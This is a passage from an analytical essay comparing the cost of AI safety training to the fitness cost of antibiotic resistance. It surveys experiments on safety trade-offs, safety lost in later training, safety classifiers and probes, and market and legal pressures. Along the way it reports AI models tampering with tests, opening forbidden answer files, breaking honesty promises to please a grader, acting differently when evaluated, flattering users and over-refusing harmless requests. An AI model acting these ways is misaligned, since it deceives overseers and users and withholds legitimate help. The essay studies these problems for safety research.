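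Later experiments on refusals gave worse results. Sun and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of safer and less safe answers. They then repeated the training with 10,000 general examples mixed in. StrongReject tests responses to harmful requests, IFEval tests how precisely a model follows instructions, and higher scores are better on both.

| Version of the model | StrongReject | IFEval |
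|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| After safety training | 97.7 | 41.2 |
| After safety training with general data | 57.3 | 64.5 |

Mixing removed most of the alignment tax but also nearly all of the safety gain. The bacterial equivalent is phenotypic reversion. When another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on example answers instead of pairs, mixing lowered both the StrongReject safety score, from 90.5 to 70.4, and the IFEval instruction-following score, from 57.3 to 53.4.

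*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones and found that more general data preserved more ability but reduced the gain in safety. General question-and-answer examples teach a model to answer, which works against safety examples that teach it not to. InstructGPT may have avoided this tradeoff because its training was mostly about being helpful, which ordinary text doesn't contradict.

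### Removing the part of a training step that does damage

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each step is a list of changes, one per parameter, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Some directions damage the model's other abilities more than others. Several methods identify the more damaging directions and keep safety training from moving the parameters in them.

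Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the next safety step would raise the first by 5 and leave the second unchanged. Errors on ordinary questions rise by 0.6 for every unit added to the first parameter and by 0.8 for every unit added to the second, so the step would raise errors by 3.

Projection splits the step (5, 0) into a part along the damaging direction (0.6, 0.8) and a part at right angles to it. The damaging part has length 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so it is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from the step leaves (3.2, −2.4). This new step changes the errors by 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. The first parameter still rises, and the second falls just enough to cancel the side effect.

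If safety depends only on the first parameter, the new step makes 64% as much progress as the old one (3.2 instead of 5), and further steps can make up the rest. But if the safety step had pointed along the damaging direction, the subtraction would have left nothing. The *marR* bacteria had a similar problem, because the same overactive genes caused both their resistance and its cost.

Sun and colleagues use this method, which they call orthogonal gradient projection. They measure one damaging direction with 100–200 examples of helpful answers and another with the same number of truthful ones. They repeat the measurement every few steps because the directions shift as the model changes. The method protects only what they measure, and only approximately. Safety training lowered the model's score on a test of factual questions from 3.3% to 1.9% when they used only the helpfulness direction,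 but to 3.2% when they used only the truthfulness direction.

The clearest success was with Qwen2.5-7B after two stages of safety training. Ordinary safety training lowered its IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9, but with projection the score was 64.0. The average score on four safety tests was about the same, 88.4 without projection and 87.8 with it. Projection slightly lowered the general knowledge score, from 72.1 to 70.6.

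Sun and colleagues tried six combinations of model and training method. Projection raised the average score on the four safety tests in four combinations and lowered it in two, by 0.6 and 2.3 points. It lowered the StrongReject score in four of the six. The largest drop was in the Llama model from the table above, whose StrongReject score fell from 97.7 to 85.9 with projection, while its IFEval score rose from 41.2 to 63.8. That is a much better trade-off than mixing achieved, but some of the recovery may still come from weaker safety.

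Projection also replaces part of the performance loss with longer training. In one comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and training with general data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Protecting what the model already computes

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) limited changes to the model's internal calculations rather than to its test errors. Each layer of a model multiplies incoming numbers by a grid of parameters. The researchers ran 1,000 general examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and recorded the numbers that entered each layer. They allowed only parameter changes that left each layer's output on those examples almost the same.

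In symbols, the rule is ΔK = 0, where Δ is the change to the original parameters W, and K holds the recorded numbers. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer gives the same output for the recorded examples as before. The changes that satisfy this rule make up the "null space" in the paper's title. Safety training can still change the layer's output for other inputs, such as harmful requests.

Niu and colleagues compared the null-space method with two other versions of the same training. Training without any restriction made the model safe, but it lost a lot of general ability. Adding the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model preserved ability but sacrificed much of the safety. The null-space method kept most of both. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on one test and from 41.9% to 19.5% on another, while scores in mathematics, code and general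 knowledge barely changed. Llama3-8B also became much safer, but its score on a test of everyday instructions fell by 3 points.

This method makes each training step take 5–8% longer than it would without any restriction. But raising the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 made the model less safe, even though it kept more of its abilities, because fewer changes satisfied the rule. A developer who wants to protect everything a commercial model can do may find that too few allowed changes remain to teach it the value.

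### Small patches

Mou and colleagues get a similar effect with a standard technique called LoRA. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small patch that can change each layer in only a few independent directions, usually eight in their experiments. They trained patches on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, without any general data. The table gives their results for Llama3.1-8B, with harmful answers measured on disguised harmful requests.

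| Training | Harmful answers | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| All parameters, mixed data | 15.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| Patch, safety data only | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

With the patch, the model was almost as safe as after full training on safety data and avoided nearly all of the loss in capability, which comes close to true compensation. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that models given the full training often refused harmless questions, so the collapse in general knowledge scores probably doesn't mean that the model forgot most of what it knew.

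The results were more mixed for the other two models. Patched Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 7.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% after full training, so part of its lower alignment tax could come from weaker safety. Patched Mistral-7B lost about 3 points on general knowledge.

To explain why patches do so little damage, the researchers compared the directions in which safety training changed each layer with the directions the layer already relied on most. On a scale where 0 means no overlap, the patches usually scored below 0.1 and full training above 0.4. The patches often changed the parameters more than full training did, so the damage seems to depend on the direction of a change and not its size.

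Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that an ordinary patch, which starts from random directions, often ends up with directions that mix safety with unrelated concepts. They instead start the patch from features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method produced 99.2% safe answers, compared with 92.0% for an ordinary patch and 92.8% for full training. The model's general ability score was 0.670 with their method, 0.652 with an ordinary patch and 0.339 after full training.

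Here safety improved while the alignment tax fell, just as some fluoroquinolone-resistant bacteria become both fitter and more resistant. But training the sparse autoencoder that the method requires takes a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had released.

### When a rival can use the same method

Projection and patches seem at first to be general improvements, because they aren't specific to safety. Gradient projection comes from research on how models can learn new skills without forgetting old ones, and LoRA is a general way to adapt a model by training only a few parameters. A company with no interest in safety can use either to train a model for law or finance.

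Patches that reduce the ability a model loses in training can shrink the alignment tax even when a rival uses them too. Suppose extra training in finance lowers any model's general ability by 4 points, and safety training lowers it by another 5. The aligned model loses 9 points and its rival, which skips safety training, loses 4, so the gap is 5. If patches remove 80% of both losses, the aligned model loses 1.8 points and its rival loses 0.8, so the gap falls to 1. The aligned model benefits more because the patches also reduce its loss from safety training.

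This depends on the method working as well for safety as for other subjects. Mou and colleagues trained patches for safety, finance and code on the same Llama model. The safety patch did the least damage to general ability and overlapped least with the directions the model already used. They didn't compare the finance and code patches with full training on the same subjects, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rival would save. It does suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests disturbs its other abilities unusually little.

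### Changing fifty words

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method meant to change only the tokens that matter for a refusal. Tokens are the words and parts of words from which a language model builds its answers.

1. The researchers run 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests through the model and find how its internal activity differs between them. Adding this difference back in while the model is running makes it refuse everything, harmless requests included. This version serves as a teacher.
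2. They compare the teacher with the original model and pick the 50 tokens whose probability the teacher raises most consistently. Among them are "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".
3. The original model then answers 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only.

The training set has 100 requests, less than 1% of what the competing methods used, but that doesn't count the 320 requests from the first step. The results below are averages over seven safety tests and five tests of general ability.

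| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

The two Qwen models appear to have become safer with almost no loss of capability, while Llama-3-8B became hardly any safer. Some gains and losses also partly cancel out in the averages. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gained 2.4 points on school mathematics and lost 2.0 on everyday instructions.

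Li and colleagues tested whether the restriction to 50 tokens kept the loss of ability small. When they trained on the whole vocabulary instead, the average score for mathematics and code fell by a further 0.4 to 3.9 points, depending on the model. They give no safety results for this version, so it may have been safer as well as less able. In another variant, a change to how the method handles probabilities cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers from 1.48% to 0.21% but lowered its general ability by 3 points.

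SafeSteer doesn't help a model without safety training, so any reduction in the alignment tax is specific to the trait. But the method only works on a model that can already refuse, because the teacher is the same model with its refusals strengthened.

Li and colleagues also ran the null-space method on their four models and got much worse results than Niu and colleagues had. It made Qwen3-4B safer, but the other three gave harmful answers about as often as before, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the two models for which Niu and colleagues had reported large gains. The two teams judged answers differently, and researchers may not tune a competing method as carefully as their own. How much either method helps will remain uncertain until someone else repeats the experiments.

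### Starting before safety training

Safety training normally comes last, after a model has learned from hundreds of billions of words of ordinary text. That text includes a great deal about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and whether different text would change its behaviour.

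The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one of them on ordinary text. For another, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI makes a high-stakes decision the way its developers would want. These included news stories, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals.

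The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one also trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions about scenarios the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then went through the same instruction and safety training. After that training, and with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the second 9%.

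With the documents present throughout the initial training, the average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45%. Adding them only near the end reduced the loss to 2 percentage points and required about a tenth as many documents. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of this training, the final model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Adding the documents late therefore kept most of the benefit, and developers can do this with an existing model without restarting its training.

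This comparison between early and late insertion is the closest the study comes to showing compensation. The main comparison instead shows a model that has more of the trait and loses a little ability as a result. To find out whether the method lowers the alignment tax, researchers would need to bring an ordinary model down to 9% with later safety training alone and measure how much ability it lost.

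It is also unclear whether the value itself caused the loss. Other developers had carefully chosen the ordinary text to produce good scores on several of the same tests, so adding any other material might lower those scores. If so, better documents could reduce the loss further. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could also account for some of the 2–4 points.

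### Cheaper checks outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second system check the conversation. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because the checking systems learn from examples based on a written list of what is allowed. They cover dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The version in the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing power needed for each answer. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

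Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It saves computing power mainly by using a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. For one open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs roughly 1% more computing power.

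The same page describes an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. These figures come from different models and different samples of conversations. A table in *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the systems more directly.

| System | Computing power relative to the previous generation | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
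| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, not by 87%. The system that uses the least computing power refuses slightly more often than the two before it, so the last cut in computing may have left a few users without an answer. The figures include every refused request, even any that were dangerous, so the rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower.

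Cunningham and colleagues found that protection improved over the same period, so the saving did not come from weakening the trait. A model without classifiers would gain nothing from more efficient ones, so both conditions for compensation hold. This is the only example here from a large commercial model. If prices followed computing costs, a rival without classifiers could have undercut the first version by about 19% and the second by about 1%.

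Anthropic did this by replacing most of the old mechanism, much as Pal and Andersson's bacteria did. The remaining overhead depends on how many conversations need the larger classifier, so it would be higher in a service where many more requests touched on dangerous subjects.

### Why refusals are an easy case

Apart from Anthropic's classifiers and InstructGPT, these results come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most of the experiments also started from models whose developers had already given them some safety training. These experiments measure the performance lost by adding more, and the "before" score already includes any loss from the earlier training.

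A harder problem is that nearly all of them treat safety as refusing harmful requests. Refusals are rare in ordinary use and have a recognisable vocabulary, so Li and colleagues can confine their training to 50 tokens, and a probe can send 94.5% of conversations through without a closer look. But a rule against misleading people also applies to ordinary tasks, such as summarising a contract, recommending a product or reporting on the model's own work, and no short list of words separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

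A value like that may be more entangled with general ability, as finance and code were in Mou and colleagues' comparison, and projection would then be less able to separate the two. Tice and colleagues come closest to testing such values, since their questions cover deception and the pursuit of power. But the models only had to pick the better of two written options, with no commercial rival offering customers the worse one.

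## How AI models lose the trait and what keeps it in demand

Lowering the alignment tax does little good if a later stage of training undoes the safety training, or if the developer has no reason to accept even the reduced tax. Selection happens both within training, where each update makes some of a model's possible answers more likely and others less likely, and in the market, where customers, courts and governments decide which developers prosper. One kind of selection can favor a value while the other works against it.

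### Safety lost as a side effect

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, for example to improve its reasoning. A common method is distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one. If those answers are all about mathematics and code, the new training doesn't reward refusing dangerous requests, just as a flask without antibiotic doesn't favor resistant bacteria. Changes that happen to weaken refusals then go uncorrected.

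In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model's share of harmful answers more than tripled after it was trained to reason. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) looked for such losses of safety across 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The study used about 22,000 harmful prompts, some of them disguised or unusually insistent, and another AI model judged whether each response was safe.

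The worst loss of safety was in a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On one set of harmful requests with added encouragement to comply, its unsafe responses rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Under the same kind of pressure, however, two other distilled models became safer and two hardly changed. Li, Zhen and colleagues call the loss of safety systematic, but these results better support the weaker claim that distillation sometimes does serious damage. Some of the distilled models also started from versions that had not been trained as assistants and probably had little safety to lose.

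The apparent loss of safety also depends on how researchers count unsafe responses. Four of the models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. On one test, they gave unsafe responses 9.3% of the time when answering directly and 16.3% when reasoning first. The second figure counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. Counting only final answers lowers it to 10.8%, so most of the increase came from responses with unsafe reasoning but a safe final answer.

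New releases have often been safer than earlier ones, even though individual stages of training can make a model less safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that newer models in the Qwen, GLM and Mistral families were safer than older ones, and they suggest that their developers now put more emphasis on safety. However, GLM-4.5-Air was still less safe than a Llama model released a year earlier.

Anthropic's own figures also show no sign of a steady decline in alignment. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and lower for models with larger-scale initial training, down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

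Unlike bacteria, a developer can put a value back into every release, so a loss in one training run need not carry over to the next. The loss becomes permanent only if the developer doesn't notice it or decides that restoring the value isn't worthwhile.

### How a reward spreads a trait it doesn't mention

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. For code and mathematics, a program usually assigns the reward by checking the result. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that because the program checks only the end result, training reinforces a solution reached by cheating as strongly as an honest one.

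Cheating can therefore spread without anyone meaning to reward it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining such changes by measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively, and measurements would let them test competing explanations.

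A related paper sets out the basic arithmetic. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population and each training update as a generation. They show that the average level of any trait then follows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average. For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the equation becomes

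change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the share of answers with the trait. The update multiplies the probability of answers with the trait by ω₁ on average, and that of answers without it by ω₀.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are honest. An update multiplies the probability of honest answers by 0.98 and of dishonest answers by 1.18. The honest share falls from 90% to 88.2%, a change of 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.98 − 1.18) = −0.018.

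The same selection acts on resistant bacteria. The relative fitness w is ω₁/ω₀, here about 0.83, and s = −ln w, or about 0.19. If every later update had the same effect, honest answers would fall to half the total after about 12 updates.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of correct suggestions varied across training runs, from 10% to 90%. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

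When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Training did not directly reward agreeing with people, but agreement spread because it often went together with a correct answer. The Price equation closely tracked the increase. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. A model that was already good at arithmetic would have gained less by copying, so the pressure on it to agree would presumably have been weaker.

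### Whether honesty gets cheaper during training

Researchers using the Price equation recalculate ω₁ and ω₀ for every update, so the cost of a trait can change during a training run, unlike the constant c in Lo and Zhao's model. The equation doesn't predict how the cost will change, which depends on how much reward answers with the trait receive compared with answers without it.

Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, and an attempt that tampers with the tests passes 80% of the time. Training favours tampering, but it also reinforces honest attempts that succeed, which improves the model's programming. If the pass rate of honest attempts rises to 78%, their disadvantage falls from 40 percentage points to 2. The improvement amounts to compensation because better programming does little to help an attempt that tampers with the tests.

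Honest attempts also have to be common enough for training to improve them. If the model learns to tamper first, few honest attempts remain to reinforce, just as a shrinking resistant population produces fewer compensatory mutations.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines a version of this problem with small models in an artificial world. Training made a new action more common only if enough groups of attempts included a success that used it. When too few groups did, the models' old habits prevailed.

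If an honest method succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the model makes eight attempts at each problem, about 0.8% of the groups of eight attempts will contain an honest success. On average, that is about 13 groups in 1,600 problems and fewer than one in 100 problems. A form of honesty that sacrifices less performance may therefore fail to spread because it rarely appears. The study's models had at most 85 million parameters, so its threshold probably doesn't carry over to commercial systems.

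Some training tasks keep an honest model from scoring as high as one that cheats. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that many automatically graded tasks seem to be faulty or impossible and mainly teach a model to cheat. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, an honest model that programs perfectly still passes only 95%, while one that always fools the checker passes 100%. Better programming can't close this gap, but the model's developer can close it by repairing or deleting the faulty tasks.

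Adding more kinds of task doesn't necessarily help. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward. (A grader is whatever scores the model's attempts.)

Rough arithmetic shows why. With 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If the developer divides the attempts evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only 100 times, while working out what the grader wants can still earn one in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

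The same argument applies to good general strategies. If doing what the user intends works across all 100 kinds of task, varied training should favour it too. The two strategies have different effects only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

### A value that depends on the grader

A model that tries to please its grader will behave honestly whenever the grader rewards honesty, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from an honest model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, from a single run without safety training.

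The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and those for the other said the reverse. Each copy then faced programming tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

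| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. The pattern was similar for harmless choices of programming style. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the results changed little during training.

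The influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, but this doesn't show that training made the model less honest overall. The early checkpoint had also broken its promise much more often before it saw the documents, which seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The run had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have kept that influence from growing.

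Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training is enough. A model that behaves honestly because it has correctly worked out that the grader rewards honesty will get full marks, so training does not push it to change how it arrived at that behaviour.

Some bacteria make their resistance proteins only when they detect the antibiotic, which avoids most of the cost at other times. A model that is honest only when graded would similarly avoid the cost of honesty the rest of the time. Its alignment tax would appear to have fallen, because it would pass the honesty tests and could still cheat elsewhere. This arrangement protects bacteria whenever they need it, but it fails a model's users, who need honesty most when no one is checking.

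Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the damage can stay within graded tasks. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated often, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to grading or hacking. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, though the researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

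Models can also behave better in use than in tests. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in practice, so the test was useful for comparing them. When a model is sensitive to a grader, its test results are less certain and may be either better or worse than its behavior in use.

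### Rewarding the value during training

Developers can counter these pressures by adding a reward for the value itself, which selects for the value during training as an antibiotic selects for resistance. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, using realistic conversations to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about the model's reasoning.

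These conversations made up only a small share of the reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, flattery and mental health. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating in other areas. Further training on harmful behaviour eroded this model's behaviour less than an ordinary model's. We would expect this from the argument about general strategies, since a trait that earns reward in many settings can spread to new ones.

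The result doesn't rule out the problem that Højmark and colleagues describe, because a model could also score well on many benchmarks by recognising what each one rewards. The resistance to harmful training is stronger evidence, because that training no longer rewarded the good behaviour.

Another approach is to reward the way a model reaches its answer. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a method from the startup Goodfire. In one test, the company gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe of the models' internal activity to penalise cheating, and says this sharply reduced the cheating. So far the company has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

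Developers can also watch for losses during training. OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. This corresponds to rejecting variants that have lost the trait, and it works only for losses that the developer can detect.

All of these methods take effort, so a developer needs a reason to use them.

### What rewards safety in the market

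A market reward can keep a value in use without covering its full initial cost if that cost is falling. Suppose that half of all AI systems have a value that initially costs 0.2 per round, measured as the selection coefficient s. Customers and governments together provide a reward of 0.05 per round, a quarter of the initial cost. The table shows the share of systems that keep the value when the cost is constant and when it halves every ten rounds.

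| Cost and reward | Share after 20 rounds | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cost, no reward | 2% | Almost none |
| Constant cost, reward of 0.05 | 5% | Almost none |
| Falling cost, no reward | 10% | 5% |
| Falling cost, reward of 0.05 | 24% | 89% |

If the cost stays constant, the reward only delays the decline. When the cost falls instead, it equals the reward after 20 rounds and is lower from then on, so the value spreads again. Half of all systems have the value again after about 57 rounds. The value recovers only if the reward lasts and the cost can fall below it.

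Customers provide some of this reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, advertises that its open-weight model Beam, whose parameters anyone can download, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. The claim appears in the report's summary alongside claims about reasoning and computing costs, so Reflection presumably expects it to appeal to customers. The summary also reports a drawback of that safety: Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests.

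But customers don't always like what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward probably weakened an existing one that had limited flattery. More generally, Booth describes how training on people's approval can make models too agreeable.

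Users who tried the update in comparison tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after widespread criticism. Users' individual approval had encouraged flattery, while the damage to OpenAI's reputation discouraged it. That damage came quickly because the flattery was obvious to many people at once. Milder flattery might have pleased users just as much without causing a scandal.

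Courts can add a financial cost. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. More than a dozen private suits also accuse OpenAI of causing harm. The company says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

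If such suits succeed, an unsafe model becomes more expensive to sell. They work best when lawyers can trace a person's harm to particular conversations. They also give developers little reason to make safe models convenient to use, because few people will sue over an unnecessary refusal. Liability alone could therefore lead to models that refuse too much.

Regulators can act before anyone is harmed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

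A fine is a weaker incentive than its size suggests, because it may never be imposed. If a safety measure costs 1% of turnover and leaving it out risks a fine of 3%, a company that cares only about money will adopt the measure only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above one in three. A company with a turnover below €500 million can face a proportionally larger fine, because the €15 million maximum is more than 3% of its turnover. The power to restrict market access is closer to an antibiotic, because it could force a rival that lacks the value out of the competition altogether.

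### Cheap models and conditional promises

Many companies choose models for reasons largely unrelated to safety. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies were attracted by low prices, easy customisation and good performance. The examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

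The chairs regard this as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work, so they had reason to emphasise how widespread it was. Their report also doesn't show that companies wanted less safety. Qwen3-Next, a Chinese open-weight model, belongs to one of the three safest families in Li, Zhen and colleagues' study. A customer who chooses a model for its price may get a safe one if its developer has already lowered the alignment tax.

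The greater difficulty is that people can cheaply remove safety training from open-weight models after downloading them. A regulator can stop a company from offering a model but can't easily recall copies that other people already have. So even if the original developer keeps the value and nearly eliminates its alignment tax, versions without the value can remain available as rivals.

Such rivals can affect a developer's commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards the company requires for models that could cause severe harm. It now allows the company to adjust those requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

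The clause makes OpenAI's requirements depend partly on the least careful of its main competitors. The clause doesn't lower the requirements by itself, and its conditions limit how far they could fall. But if several developers adopted similar clauses, one company dropping its safeguards could allow all the others to weaken theirs. Bacteria have no equivalent, because a sensitive strain can outgrow resistant cells but doesn't cause them to give up their resistance.

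### Cheaper safety or less of it

Pal and Andersson's bacteria evolved drug resistance that slowed their growth less because they were under two pressures at once. The drug killed cells that lost their resistance, and faster-growing cells displaced slower ones. AI developers similarly need pressure both to keep a value in their models and to reduce its cost. Without pressure to reduce the cost, they can put up with expensive or overcautious safety. They can also save money by dropping the value if nothing pushes them to keep it.

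Both pressures apply to refusing requests for help with weapons. A serious failure would harm the developer's reputation and could bring lawsuits or new laws, while customers dislike unnecessary refusals and pay for the extra computing power. As one would expect under these conditions, Anthropic's classifiers came to protect better, refuse less often and use far less computing power. Rinehart's claim that competition drives companies to build better alignment tools fits this kind of case best.

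The first pressure is weak for flattery. Users often reward flattery, and people sue only over its most harmful results. A developer that removed most of it could lose customers to one that didn't, so competition probably favours as much flattery as a company can offer without causing another scandal.

Honesty about a model's own work falls in between. A business that pays for software wants to know whether it works, so it has good reason to prefer a model that admits failure. But the business can reward honesty only if it discovers the lies. A customer who only checks that the tests pass creates the same pressure as the automatic grader in training, and a model can satisfy both by tampering with the tests.

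Customers can do even less about a model that secretly works against its developer's intentions, because good behaviour during ordinary use is no evidence that the model isn't doing so. Only someone with access to the model's training and internal use is likely to find out. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The company then reached agreements with four organisations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, planned to send six people for four months. Its task includes checking whether training encouraged secret disobedience.

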